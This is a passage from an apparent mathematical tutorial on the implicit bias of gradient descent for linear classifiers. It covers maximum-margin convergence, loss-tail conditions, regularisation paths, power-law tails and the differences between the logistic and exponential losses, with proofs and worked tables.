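½·d‖r‖²/dt = (1/t)·Σ α_n(exp(-q_n) - 1)q_n + Σ' t^(-ŵ·x_n)·exp(-w̃·x_n)·exp(-q_n)q_n

where Σ runs over the support vectors and Σ' over all other examples. The support vectors can only shrink r, because exp(-q) - 1 and q always have opposite signs. The other examples can lengthen r, but not by much. The product q·exp(-q) never exceeds 1, and ŵ·x_n is at least some θ > 1 for all of them, so their sum is at most a constant times t^(-θ). The integral of t^(-θ) from 1 to infinity is finite, so ‖r‖ stays bounded, which completes the proof.

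If the support vectors span all the inputs, r even tends to zero. For the dataset with two examples, α is (1, ¼), which gives w̃ = (0, 0.69). In the exact solution, w - ŵ log t also approaches (0, 0.69), whatever the starting point. The starting point can affect the limit only through a component perpendicular to every input, such as w₂ in the one-example case.

### A second proof and its origin in boosting

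Gunasekar and colleagues found another route for the exponential loss, which compares how fast the loss falls with how fast the weights grow. In gradient flow from w = 0, -log L rises at the rate ‖∇L‖²/L. This is at least γ‖∇L‖, because ‖∇L‖ ≥ γL. Meanwhile ‖w‖ grows at a rate of at most ‖∇L‖. It follows that -log L(t) ≥ γ‖w(t)‖ - log L(0). The smallest margin is at least -log L(t), so

normalised margin ≥ γ - log L(0)/‖w(t)‖

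This argument needs no exception for special datasets. But it relies on the exponential loss being equal to the absolute value of its slope at every margin, so it does not apply unchanged to other losses.

Nacson and colleagues derived an explicit bound for finite steps from this argument. For N examples with inputs of norm at most 1, weights that start at zero and η = 1/N, the margin gap after t steps is at most (1 + log N)/log(γ²t/N). With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.1, the bound guarantees half of the maximum margin only after about 10^74 steps. Actual runs can do much better, and Bao proves that the weights roughly align with the maximum-margin direction far sooner than the asymptotic rates suggest.

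The comparison of loss and length comes from the theory of boosting. AdaBoost repeatedly picks one simple classifier and changes its weight in the combined vote, which is coordinate descent on the exponential loss. Since the 1990s theorists have linked its accuracy to large L1 margins, in which the sum of the absolute weights replaces the Euclidean length. But AdaBoost does not always reach the largest L1 margin, as Cynthia Rudin, Ingrid Daubechies and Robert Schapire showed in 2004 with a dataset of eight examples and eight simple classifiers.

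Telgarsky (2013), in *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting*, showed that smaller steps solve this problem. If every step is multiplied by a factor ν, then under one of the step rules in the paper the L1 margin after t rounds on m examples is at least

γ(1 - ν/2) - log(m)/(tνγ)

where γ is now the largest L1 margin. On the dataset of Rudin and colleagues, ν = 0.5 was small enough to reach the maximum. Telgarsky's theorem also went beyond the exponential loss. It required the loss, its slope and its curvature to stay within constant factors of exp(-z), with ratios that tend to 1 at large margins, and the logistic loss meets this requirement. Gunasekar and colleagues then extended the argument from coordinate descent to steepest descent in any norm. Each method finds the maximum margin as measured in its own norm, which for gradient descent is the Euclidean margin of the support vector machine.

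### Where each assumption enters

The inequality ‖∇L‖ ≥ γL holds with a positive γ because the data are separable. Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, working in parallel with Soudry and colleagues, also analysed the borderline case in which the data are not separable but the weights still grow without limit.

Smoothness and the step size matter because real training takes finite steps. The total loss on the training set is M-smooth with M = βσ², and one step of gradient descent reduces it by at least η(1 - Mη/2)‖∇L‖². This amount is positive if η < 2/M. The loss can never fall below zero, so all the reductions together cannot exceed the initial loss:

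Σ ‖∇L(w(t))‖² ≤ L(w(0)) / (η(1 - Mη/2))

Soudry and colleagues use this finite sum to show that the gradient tends to zero and to bound the error that finite steps add to ‖r‖².

If the gradient tends to zero, the slope of the loss at every example does too, because all the terms in the earlier sum for w*·∇L have the same sign. With a loss whose slope also vanishes at minus infinity, this could happen because some example is very badly misclassified. The condition on the left side rules this out, so every margin must go to plus infinity.

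The proof does not use convexity. A convex decreasing loss always meets the left-side condition, because its slope never gets flatter as the margin falls. Only non-convex losses need to be checked for this condition.

The exponential loss satisfies the left-side condition but has no finite β, because its curvature exp(-z) is unbounded. The proof still works because the curvature of the total loss at w is at most L(w) when no input is longer than 1. If the step size η is below 1/L(w(0)), the loss never rises, so the curvature stays below 1/η throughout training. When training starts at w = 0, L(w(0)) equals the number of examples N, so the limit on η is 1/N, or 1 if the loss is averaged instead of summed. For longer inputs, Gunasekar and colleagues use the limit 1/(B²L(w(t))), where B is the length of the longest input, together with a fixed cap on the step size. Their theorem gives the limit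 as the larger of the two, but the proof needs the smaller.

Exceeding this limit can make the margin converge extremely slowly. Take the dataset with two examples and start at (-5, 0), where the loss is 149.4 and the permitted step size is about 0.0017. A single step with η = 1 moves the weights to about (143.4, 2). The gradient for w₁ is then practically zero, while w₂ grows logarithmically and reaches only 7.6 after a million steps, when the normalised margin is 0.11 instead of 0.89. In exact arithmetic the margin would eventually reach 0.89, but only after more than 10^61 steps.

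With a tight exponential tail, the slope falls fast enough for the examples with the smallest margins to dominate the gradient. Nacson and colleagues point out that if the slope falls like a power of 1/z instead, the contribution of the other examples never becomes negligible. The exponential form also makes the weights grow like log t. If the slope falls like exp(-az), the weights grow like ŵ(log t)/a, and the constant c affects only the residual.

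The word "tight" refers to the relative error in the slope, which must itself vanish exponentially. Support vectors have margins close to log t, so an error of exp(-μz) becomes roughly t^(-μ). Soudry and colleagues show that the resulting growth of ‖r‖² per step is at most a constant times t to the power

-min(θ, 1 + 1.5μ₊, 1 + 0.5μ₋)

apart from terms that already have a finite sum. Every number in the minimum is greater than 1, so the total growth is finite and r stays bounded. A looser tail can still lead to the maximum-margin direction, but it needs a different proof.

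None of these steps depends on the shape of the loss at moderate margins, so a theorem about the exponential loss can apply to a loss that is quite different near zero. For example, two losses that agree only beyond z = 10 lead to the same direction if both meet the other conditions.

One assumption concerns the data instead of the loss. The vector w̃ exists only if α_n > 0 for every support vector, because exp(-w̃·x_n) is never zero. The examples (1, 0) and (1, 1) violate this. Here ŵ = (1, 0) gives both of them a margin of exactly 1, but ŵ equals the example (1, 0) on its own, so the coefficient of (1, 1) is zero. Gradient flow from zero follows the curve

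w₁ = exp(w₂) + w₂ - 1

so w₂ grows like log w₁, which is about log log t. The direction still tends to (1, 0), only more slowly. Almost any small change to the data removes the problem. Moving (1, 1) to (1.1, 1) gives it a margin above 1, and moving it to (0.9, 1) gives it a positive coefficient.

### The conditions as a checklist

The list below applies to a linear classifier trained without a weight penalty, using full-batch gradient descent with a fixed step size. The first four conditions make every margin grow to infinity. The fifth determines the direction and the rate, and the sixth affects only the residual.

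| Condition | How to check it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separable data | A linear program finds weights that give every example a positive margin | A positive γ and no finite minimiser |
| 2. Strictly decreasing loss with a lower bound | ℓ'(z) is negative at every z and tends to 0 as z goes to plus infinity | Weights that grow without limit once the gradient vanishes |
| 3. Slope that does not vanish on the left | ℓ'(z) does not tend to 0 as z goes to minus infinity; automatic for convex losses | No way for the gradient to vanish while an example stays misclassified |
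| 4. Smooth loss and small enough steps | The curvature of ℓ is at most β in size and η < 2/(βσ²); for the exponential loss, η < 1/L(w(0)) with inputs no longer than 1 | A loss that falls at every step and a gradient that tends to zero |
| 5. Tight exponential tail | -ℓ'(z)·exp(az) tends to a positive constant, with an error that vanishes exponentially | The maximum-margin direction, growth like log t and a margin gap of order 1/log t |
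| 6. No support vector with a zero coefficient | The coefficients α_n of the support vector machine solution are positive for all support vectors | A bounded residual; without it, the same direction at a slightly slower rate |

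## Testing the right tail of a loss

The right tail of a loss describes how fast the loss and its slope vanish at large positive margins. The tight exponential tail condition in the checklist guarantees that gradient descent finds the maximum-margin direction, but a looser condition on the right tail is enough for the direction alone. The probit loss, for example, fails the checklist's condition because its slope vanishes faster than any exponential exp(-az), yet gradient descent on it still finds the maximum-margin direction.

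### Writing the slope as an exponential

Nacson and colleagues write the slope of a strictly decreasing loss as

ℓ'(z) = -exp(-f(z))

so f(z) = -log(-ℓ'(z)). Each example counts in the gradient in proportion to the size of its slope. An example with margin z₁ therefore outweighs one with margin z₂ by a factor of exp(f(z₂) - f(z₁)). When the weights double in length, every margin doubles too, so the thing to check is how this factor behaves for two margins in a fixed ratio, such as z and 2z.

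The test is to compute z·f'(z) at large margins z. If it is at least K at all margins beyond some point, then f(2z) - f(z) is at least K·log 2 there. So if z·f'(z) goes to infinity, examples with smaller margins eventually outweigh the others by any given factor. If z·f'(z) converges to a finite number k, the slope falls roughly like z^(-k), and an example never counts for much more than 2^k times as much as one with twice its margin.

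The table gives f and the size of its slope for the four losses and for a loss equal to 1/z beyond z = 1. The last column is the weight of an example with margin 4 relative to one with margin 5.

| Loss | f(z) | Slope at 1 | at 2 | at 4 | at 8 | Margin 4 relative to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | z | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.0183 | 0.000335 | 2.72 |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(z)) | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.0180 | 0.000335 | 2.69 |
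| Sigmoid | z + 2 log(1 + exp(-z)) | 0.197 | 0.105 | 0.0177 | 0.000335 | 2.66 |
| Probit | z²/2 + log Φ(z) + 0.92 | 0.288 | 0.055 | 0.00013 | 5 × 10^-15 | 90 |
| 1/z | 2 log z | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 1.56 |

For large z, z·f'(z) is about z for the exponential, logistic and sigmoid losses and about z² for the probit loss, so all four pass. For the loss 1/z, it is exactly 2. Between margins 4 and 8, the slope shrinks by a factor of 55 for the exponential loss, 26 billion for the probit loss and 4 for 1/z. The slope of 1/z also shrinks by a factor of 4 between margins 40 and 80.

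### Competing definitions

Papers define a fast tail in several ways, and the definitions do not cover the same losses.

Nacson and colleagues call a tail super-polynomial if the slope vanishes faster than every power of 1/z, that is, if f(z)/log z goes to infinity. They also require that the loss is analytic, that it is convex beyond some margin, and that z·f'(z) has a limit, which may be infinite. Fast decay alone would not be enough. For example, a loss made of straight lines joining the values exp(-k²) at z = 2^k, with the corners slightly rounded, is convex and vanishes faster than every power. But it falls by less than half between 2^k and 1.5·2^k, so the loss of an example with two thirds of another's margin need not dominate the other's loss.

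Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, put the condition on the loss itself. Their ratio test requires that, for every ε between 0 and 1,

ℓ((1 - ε)t)/ℓ(t) → ∞ as t → ∞

Nacson and colleagues prove that their conditions imply the ratio test, but leave open whether the converse holds. It fails for f(z) = z + sin z. The loss then always lies between exp(-z)/e and e·exp(-z), so it passes the ratio test, but z·f'(z) keeps oscillating between 0 and roughly 2z and has no limit.

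In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) use "exponential tail" for a much wider class of losses than Soudry and colleagues do. The class includes exp(-z³), which has no tight exponential tail because its slope divided by exp(-az) goes to zero for every a. They also use f differently, writing the loss rather than its slope as exp(-f(z)).

| Definition | Condition at large margins | Examples that pass | Examples that fail |
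|---|---|---|---|
| Tight exponential tail (Soudry and colleagues) | Slope equals c·exp(-az), with a relative error that vanishes exponentially | Exponential, logistic, sigmoid | Probit, exp(-z³), 1/z |
| Super-polynomial tail (Nacson and colleagues) | f(z)/log z → ∞, plus the regularity conditions | The same three, probit, slope exp(-(log z)²) | f(z) = z + sin z, 1/z |
| Ratio test (Rosset and colleagues) | ℓ((1 - ε)t)/ℓ(t) → ∞ for every ε | All of the above except 1/z | 1/z and every other power |
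| "Exponential tail" (Lyu and Li) | Loss equals exp(-f(z)) and z·f'(z) rises to infinity, plus regularity conditions for networks | Exponential, logistic, exp(-z³) | 1/z and every other power |

For a linear classifier, the ratio test is the right test when only the direction matters. It is also worth checking whether the loss has a tight exponential tail, because that condition gives the log t growth and the rates as well as the direction.

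### Why the ratio test works

The test concerns the regularisation path, which is the curve that the loss minimisers trace as the allowed length of the weights grows from zero to infinity. Let u be the maximum-margin direction, with normalised margin γ, and let v be another unit vector whose smallest margin m is less than γ. We scale both to length t.

Under tu every example has a margin of at least tγ, so the total loss over N examples is at most N·ℓ(tγ). Under tv some example has margin tm, so the total loss is at least ℓ(tm). If m is positive, ℓ(tm)/ℓ(tγ) goes to infinity by the ratio test with 1 - ε = m/γ. If m is zero or negative, the ratio also goes to infinity, because ℓ(tm) is at least ℓ(0) while ℓ(tγ) goes to zero. The ratio therefore exceeds N for all large enough t, and tv then has a larger total loss than tu.

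Suppose that, for some fixed δ > 0, the directions along the regularisation path had a smallest margin of at most γ - δ at arbitrarily large lengths B. Each of those solutions would have a total loss of at least ℓ(B(γ - δ)), which exceeds N·ℓ(Bγ) for large B. Bu would then have a smaller loss, contradicting the solution's optimality. The normalised margin of the path therefore tends to γ. Since u is the only unit vector that attains γ, the direction tends to u.

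The proof requires only that the loss never increases with the margin, so the loss need not be convex. Rosset and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the condition is also necessary for convex losses that tend to zero.

The argument also gives the length t that the weights must exceed before the direction with the larger smallest margin is certain to have the lower loss. With 1,000 examples and smallest margins of 0.2 and 0.1, that length is 69 for the exponential loss and about 21 for the probit loss. For 1/z, the ratio of the losses at the two margins is 2 at every length, so it never reaches 1,000.

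A second version of the theorem covers losses that reach zero at a finite margin, including the hinge loss. As the penalty on the weights vanishes, the regularised hinge solutions tend to the maximum-margin direction. Gradient descent on the hinge loss without a penalty need not tend to that direction, as the run that stopped at (1, 3) showed, so a result for the regularisation path is not enough to prove the same result for gradient descent.

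### From the regularisation path to gradient descent

Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) prove in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* that the direction of gradient descent, w(t)/‖w(t)‖, has a limit if and only if the direction of the regularisation path has one, and that the two limits are the same. Their theorem assumes linearly separable data with inputs of length at most 1, and a differentiable loss that is convex and strictly decreasing to zero. The step size η must be at most 1/(2R(w(0))), where R is the average loss, and small enough that every step lowers R by at least (η/2)‖∇R‖².

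The theorem has no condition on the tail. Combined with the ratio test, it shows that gradient descent finds the maximum-margin direction for every convex, strictly decreasing loss that passes the test. These include the exponential, logistic and probit losses, and the loss with f(z) = z + sin z, which neither Soudry and colleagues nor Nacson and colleagues cover. Nacson and colleagues assumed that the weights and the gradients converge in direction. The theorem does not need that assumption for a linear classifier with a convex loss, but it gives no convergence rate.

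The main step of the proof is short for gradient flow. Let v now be the limit direction of the regularisation path, and let α be a small positive number. Ji and colleagues first show that v has a positive margin. Stretching v by a factor of 1 + α then raises every margin by a fixed share of the length, which more than makes up for the small gap between v and the path at any finite length. So for every sufficiently long w,

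L((1 + α)‖w‖v) ≤ L(w)

A convex function lies above its tangent plane, so ∇L(w)·((1 + α)‖w‖v - w) ≤ 0. Since dw/dt = -∇L(w), this rearranges to

(dw/dt)·v ≥ (1/(1 + α))·d‖w‖/dt

The component of w along v therefore grows at least 1/(1 + α) times as fast as w. In the limit, the cosine of the angle between w and v is at least 1/(1 + α). Because α can be as small as we like, the angle goes to zero.

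The proof of the converse uses the fact that, for a convex loss, a small enough gradient step never takes the weights further from a point with lower loss. The regularised solution of length B has lower loss than the current weights as long as they are shorter than B. If gradient descent converged to one direction while the regularisation path kept pointing in a different one, it would eventually have to move away from one of these solutions, which is a contradiction.

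Ji and colleagues also treat partly separable data, for losses with positive curvature. Within the space spanned by the inseparable examples, gradient descent and the regularization path converge to the same finite point. Perpendicular to that space, if either converges in direction, the other again converges to the same direction.

A limit direction need not exist. Ji and colleagues construct a smooth, convex, strictly decreasing loss that switches between exp(-z) and 1/z infinitely often, with the switches placed so that the path swings back and forth forever. This loss is exactly exponential over long stretches, so slopes computed numerically on a finite range of margins cannot replace the formula for f.

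### What happens with a power-law tail

If the loss equals z^(-b) beyond z = 1, for some b > 0, then ℓ((1 - ε)t)/ℓ(t) is (1 - ε)^(-b) at every t, and the ratio test fails. Doubling the weights multiplies every example's loss by the same 2^(-b), so the balance between the examples stays as it was. Ji and colleagues prove that the regularisation path still has a limit direction, and gradient descent shares it. It is the unit vector u with the smallest value of

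Σ 1/(u·x_n)^b

In the dataset with examples (1, 0) and (0, 2), minimising this sum gives w₂/w₁ = 2^(-b/(b+2)). The maximum-margin direction has a ratio of 0.5 and a normalised margin of 0.894. For b = 1, the ratio is 0.79 and the margin is 0.783. For b = 10, the ratio is 0.56 and the margin is 0.872. Both values get closer to those of the maximum-margin direction as b increases, but don't reach them for any finite b.

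The reduction in margin is small here because there are only two examples. Ji and colleagues give a dataset on which it grows with the number of examples, N. All labels are +1, N - 1 examples lie at (0.1, 0.1), and one lies at (0.6, -0.8). The largest possible normalised margin is 0.136 for every N. With the loss 1/z, the N - 1 identical examples influence the classifier so much that the single example's normalised margin is only 0.028 for N = 1,000, and about 0.001 for N = 1,000,000. For general b, the margin on this dataset shrinks like N^(-1/(b+1)).

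An identity used in their proofs explains how this can happen. A regularised solution points along the negative gradient of the loss. If we take the inner product of that gradient with the maximum-margin direction, we find that the average of the normalised margins, weighted by the size of the loss's slope at each example, is at least γ. When the tail passes the ratio test, nearly all the weight falls on the smallest margins, so they must be close to γ. With a power-law tail, the other examples keep a fixed share of the weight, so 999 large margins can offset one small one in the average.

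For a fixed γ, the limiting margin of a loss with a z^(-b) tail is at least of order N^(-1/(b+1)) on every separable dataset. For any convex, strictly decreasing loss whose path has a limit direction, the limiting margin is at least γ²/(2N).

Shamir (2020), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, gives a guarantee for most of the examples instead of the worst one. It covers gradient descent from zero with small enough steps, on a smooth, convex, decreasing loss that equals z^(-b) beyond z = 1. Suppose the average loss has fallen to ε. Then for any p between ε and 1, at least a share 1 - p of the examples have a normalised margin above

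(γ/2)·p^(1/b)

With b = 1, for example, 90% of the examples have a margin above γ/20. With b = 4 the figure is 0.28γ.

In the proof, ℓ⁻¹(ε) is the margin at which the loss equals ε. Convexity keeps the length of the weights below 2ℓ⁻¹(ε)/γ. The average loss is at most ε, so at most a share p of the examples can have a loss of ε/p or more. The rest have margins above ℓ⁻¹(ε/p), and dividing by the length of the weights shows that their normalized margins exceed (γ/2)·ℓ⁻¹(ε/p)/ℓ⁻¹(ε). For a power-law tail, the ratio ℓ⁻¹(ε/p)/ℓ⁻¹(ε) is p^(1/b) however small the loss becomes. For the exponential loss it is log(p/ε)/log(1/ε), which rises to 1 for every p as training continues.

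Shamir's bound is pessimistic for the majority of points in the dataset with repeated copies. With N = 1,000 and the loss 1/z, the 999 copies end with a normalised margin of 0.139, slightly larger than their margin under the maximum-margin classifier.

### Choosing a power-law tail on purpose

Favouring the majority at the expense of one example can be reasonable. Rosset and colleagues doubted that maximum-margin classifiers predict best, and expected regularised models to do better in many cases. In one case, the maximum-margin direction is plainly the wrong target.

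When one class is much more common in the training data than it will be in use, the classical correction is importance weighting, which multiplies each example's loss by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training. Earlier work found that these weights have almost no effect when a model fits all its training data. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to the loss's exponential tail.

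Multiplying exp(-z) by an importance weight c gives exp(-(z - log c)), so the weight subtracts a fixed amount, log c, from the margin. This amount becomes negligible as margins grow without limit. A weight of 5 is also equivalent to five copies of the example, which leave the support vector machine's solution unchanged. With a power-law tail, c·z^(-b) equals (z/c^(1/b))^(-b), so the weight divides the margin by a constant factor, which matters as much at margin 1,000 as at margin 10.

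Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the weighted loss then converges in direction to the unit vector u that minimises Σ c_n/(u·x_n)^b. The limit does not depend on the starting point or on the shape of the loss at small and negative margins, provided the loss is convex, differentiable and strictly decreasing and the steps are small. In the two-example dataset with b = 1, a weight of 8 on the second example raises the limit of w₂/w₁ from 0.79 to 1.59. With the exponential loss, the limit is 0.5 for any positive weights.

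They analyse how this affects test error when each class forms a cluster and there are far more dimensions than examples. The majority class has τ times as many training examples as the minority, and the test data are balanced. The maximum-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is large. If the loss has the tail 1/z and minority examples get a weight close to τ³, the bound on the error goes to zero as the sample grows, under their conditions on the dimension and the distance between the clusters.

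The cube is surprising because the textbook weight is τ, but it follows from the formula for the limit. In this many dimensions the inputs are almost perpendicular, so the classifier is close to a linear combination of them. Minimising the weighted sum makes each input's coefficient proportional to the cube root of its weight. For the minority to have as much influence as a majority τ times its size, its coefficients must be τ times larger, which requires a weight of τ³. In a simulation with 100 examples and a million features, τ³ gave the lowest error at every imbalance tested, although τ also did well when the imbalance was mild.

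The theory covers linear classifiers, but Wang and colleagues also trained neural networks on an imbalanced two-class version of CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a dataset of faces with a misleading correlation between features and labels. The weighted power-law loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy. Importance weights also have an effect under cross-entropy if training stops early or includes a penalty on the model's weights, because the margins then stay finite.

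### Losses with the same tail and different left sides

Passing the ratio test settles nothing about misclassified examples. The clearest illustration is the alpha-loss, a family that Sypherd and colleagues study in *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification* (2019). With σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(-z)) and a parameter α > 0, the loss is

(α/(α - 1))·(1 - σ(z)^(1 - 1/α))

Setting α = 1/2 gives the exponential loss. The limit as α goes to 1 is the logistic loss, and the limit as α goes to infinity is the sigmoid loss. Every loss in the family is classification-calibrated. If the label +1 has probability p, the best score is α·log(p/(1 - p)), so the best scores grow with α and become infinite for the sigmoid loss.

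Differentiating gives one formula for the whole family:

f(z) = z + (2 - 1/α)·log(1 + exp(-z))

The second term decays exponentially as z grows, so every alpha-loss has a tight exponential tail with the same constants, a = c = 1. On the left, the slope behaves like exp((1 - 1/α)z), which depends on α. The table shows the size of the slope for four values of α.

| α | Loss | At z = 10 | At z = 0 | At z = -10 |
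|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Exponential | 0.000045 | 1 | 22,026 |
| 1 | Logistic | 0.000045 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | (no common name) | 0.000045 | 0.354 | 0.0067 |
| ∞ | Sigmoid | 0.000045 | 0.25 | 0.000045 |

The loss is non-convex, and its slope on the left vanishes, exactly when α > 1. All these losses pass the ratio test, whose proof does not use convexity, so even the sigmoid loss has a regularisation path that tends to the maximum-margin direction. But each point on that path is a global minimiser for its length. For α > 1 the theorem of Ji and colleagues does not apply, and gradient descent may not follow the path.

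## The logistic loss: what carries over from the exponential loss and what does not

The logistic loss has the same right tail as the exponential loss, but grows only linearly on misclassified examples. On separable data, gradient descent converges to the same direction at the same rates with both losses, but the two can produce different classifiers when the data is non-separable.

### The checklist

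Conditions 1 and 6 of the checklist depend only on the data, so each holds for both losses or for neither. The table covers the other four.

| Condition | Logistic loss | Exponential loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Strictly decreasing, with a lower bound | Slope -1/(1 + exp(z)), negative everywhere and tending to 0 on the right | Slope -exp(-z), likewise |
| 3. Slope that does not vanish on the left | Tends to -1 | Tends to minus infinity |
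| 4. Smooth loss and small enough steps | Curvature at most 1/4, so η < 8/σ² from any starting point | Unbounded curvature, so the limit on η depends on the initial loss |
| 5. Tight exponential tail | Relative error below exp(-z) | Exact |

For condition 5, write the size of the logistic slope as exp(-z)/(1 + exp(-z)). Since 1/(1 + x) lies between 1 - x and 1 for every positive x,

exp(-z)(1 - exp(-z)) ≤ -ℓ'(z) ≤ exp(-z)

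This is the definition of a tight exponential tail with a = c = 1 and μ₋ = 1. The upper bound needs no error term, so μ₊ can be as large as we like. In the proof of Soudry and colleagues, ‖r‖² then grows by at most order t^(-min(θ, 1.5)) at step t, and the sum of these bounds over all steps is still finite.

Condition 4 matters in practice. For the dataset with examples (1, 0) and (0, 2), σ is 2, so the theorem covers any step size below 2 for the logistic loss. From (-5, 0) with η = 1, the first step moves w₁ by just under 1, whereas with the exponential loss it moved w₁ by 148. After a million steps, the normalised margin is about 0.876 for the logistic run and 0.11 for the exponential run, and the maximum possible is 0.894. The theorem does not cover step sizes above the limit, and with these the loss can oscillate before it settles.

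### What transfers on separable data

The weights again follow ŵ log t + ρ(t), with the same bounds on the growth of the residual ρ(t). All the rates in the earlier table also hold.

Soudry and colleagues prove that for almost all datasets whose support vectors span all the inputs, ρ(t) tends to a fixed vector. That vector depends on the data, the step size and the starting point, but on the loss only through its tail. Two runs that differ only in whether they use the exponential or the logistic loss therefore approach each other.

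The case of one example at x = 1 shows how quickly this happens. Gradient flow with the logistic loss follows

dw/dt = 1/(1 + exp(w))

Multiplying by 1 + exp(w) and integrating from a start at zero gives

w + exp(w) = t + 1

The exponential loss gives exp(w) = t + 1, so the only difference is the extra w on the left.

| Time t | Weight, exponential loss | Weight, logistic loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
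| 1 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 2.18 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 4.57 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 6.90 | 0.007 |

For large t, the difference is about (log t)/t. In the two-example dataset, the ratio w₂/w₁ at t = 1 is 1.48 with the logistic loss and 1.16 with the exponential loss. By t = 100, the ratios are 0.654 and 0.649.

If some inputs lie outside the span of the support vectors, the residuals can converge to different values under the two losses. Suppose the examples are (1, 0) and (2, 1), both with label +1. The support vector machine solution is (1, 0), and only the first example is a support vector. When training starts at zero, w₁ grows like log t, while w₂ converges to (log 4)/3 ≈ 0.46 with the exponential loss and to about 0.50 with the logistic loss. The direction of w still converges to (1, 0) with both losses.

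The early phase differs most when training starts with a badly misclassified example. Suppose the only training example starts with a margin of -20. Gradient flow raises the margin to zero by about t = 1 with the exponential loss, but only at t = 21 with the logistic loss, because the logistic loss's slope never exceeds 1 in size. With gradient descent, the logistic loss is faster. It takes about 20 steps with η = 1, while the exponential loss requires a step size below exp(-20) and takes about 485 million steps.

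The losses also differ on new examples that the limiting classifier gets wrong. On these examples, the logistic loss grows like log t and the exponential loss grows like a power of t, although the predictions are the same.

### Adapting the proofs

Many proofs for the exponential loss use the fact that the slope and the loss are equal in size. For the logistic loss the size of the slope is

-ℓ'(z) = 1 - exp(-ℓ(z))

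When an example's logistic loss is 0.01, the magnitude of its slope is 99.5% of the loss. This percentage falls to 72% at a margin of zero, where the loss is 0.69, and to 20% when the loss is 5. A proof that relies on the slope and the loss being equal in magnitude, as they are for the exponential loss, has to allow for this gap.

One way to adapt a proof from the exponential loss to the logistic loss is to start the argument once the two losses are close. Ji and Telgarsky (2018) do this in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, where they prove their result for the exponential loss first. Their proof for the logistic loss starts once the average loss over n examples is below ε/n, so that no example has a loss above ε. From then on, the magnitude of the slope is at least 1 - ε times the loss for every example, and the exponential loss is at most twice the logistic loss.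 The rest of the argument then works with slightly worse constants. They also have to bound the length of the weights at the new starting time, because any change in the weights before then counts as an error that later growth must outweigh.

*Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis* (2019) gives a margin guarantee for gradient descent with step sizes that grow as the loss falls. The guarantee applies from the start for the exponential loss, but only after (256 log n)²/γ² steps for the logistic loss. With n = 1,000 examples and γ = 0.1, that is about 313 million steps.

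Another way is to change the quantity that the proof tracks. The second proof for the exponential loss tracked -log L, where L is the total loss. Lyu and Li replace -log L with ℓ⁻¹(L), the margin at which a single example has loss L. For the logistic loss, this is -log(exp(L) - 1). No example's loss exceeds L, so the smallest margin is at least ℓ⁻¹(L).

For a linear classifier under gradient flow, the argument takes three steps.

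1. Since L falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², ℓ⁻¹(L) rises at the rate ‖∇L‖²/(1 - exp(-L)).
2. Let S be the sum of the slope sizes 1 - exp(-ℓ_n) over all examples. Separability gives ‖∇L‖ ≥ γS. The function 1 - exp(-x) is concave and zero at x = 0, so S ≥ 1 - exp(-L).
3. So ℓ⁻¹(L) rises at a rate of at least γ‖∇L‖, while ‖w‖ grows at a rate of at most ‖∇L‖.

With N examples and a start at w = 0, L begins at N log 2, and the result is

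normalised margin ≥ γ - log(2^N - 1)/‖w(t)‖

The exponential loss gives the same bound with log N in place of log(2^N - 1). For 1,000 examples these numbers are 6.9 and 693, so the logistic bound requires a weight norm about 100 times as large for the same guarantee. Starting the bound at the time t₀ when L falls to log 2 avoids this large constant. From t₀ onwards, the normalised margin is at least γ(1 - ‖w(t₀)‖/‖w(t)‖).

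Bao uses a similar inequality to extend the result on early, rough alignment with the maximum-margin direction to the logistic loss. For the logistic loss, the bound ‖∇L‖ ≥ γL, where L is now the average loss, has γ multiplied by (1 - exp(-nL(0)))/(nL(0)). When training starts from zero, this factor is 0.54 for two examples and 0.0014 for 1,000. It is so small for 1,000 because the bound allows for the case where one example accounts for the entire loss. The alignment time has the same form for both losses, but the constants in the logistic bound can be far worse.

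Some recent papers cover both losses from the start, so they need no separate extension. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) treats losses of the form exp(-φ(z)), where φ is increasing and convex with bounded first and second derivatives. Here φ'(z) is the size of the loss's slope divided by the loss. This ratio is always 1 for the exponential loss, and for the logistic loss it rises from 0 towards 1 as z increases.

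*The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) proves its main theorems for cross-entropy, the multi-class form of the logistic loss, and extends them to the exponential loss in an appendix. The theorems use a proxy function that stays close to the loss. For the exponential loss, the proxy is the loss itself, so the ratio between them is exactly 1.

### When a paper gives no proof

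Papers often state without proof that a result for the exponential loss also holds for the logistic loss. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) state all the theorems in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* for the exponential loss "for simplicity". They add that the results "should also extend" to any strictly monotone loss with a tight exponential tail.

Nacson and colleagues later extended one of those theorems, the one on fully connected networks of linear layers, to the logistic loss. Their version keeps the original assumptions that the training loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. It does not cover the convolutional networks in the original paper, for which the limiting classifier is different.

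In other cases the claim needs no new proof. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) allows either the exponential or the logistic loss and cites Soudry and colleagues for the limit of gradient descent. The paper uses a linear classifier and assumes separable data, so the cited theorem applies to both losses.

To check an unproved claim, look for the steps in the original proof that depend on the exact form of the exponential loss.

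| Step in the exponential-loss proof | With the logistic loss |
|---|---|
| The slope equals the loss in size | Nearly true once every example's loss is small |
| The curvature is at most the loss | True at every margin |
| The smallest margin is at least -log L | Replace -log L with -log(exp(L) - 1) |
| An example with margin z₁ outweighs one with margin z₂ by exp(z₂ - z₁) | Nearly true if both margins are large; two badly misclassified examples have almost equal weight |
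| Every margin goes to infinity | True on separable data only |

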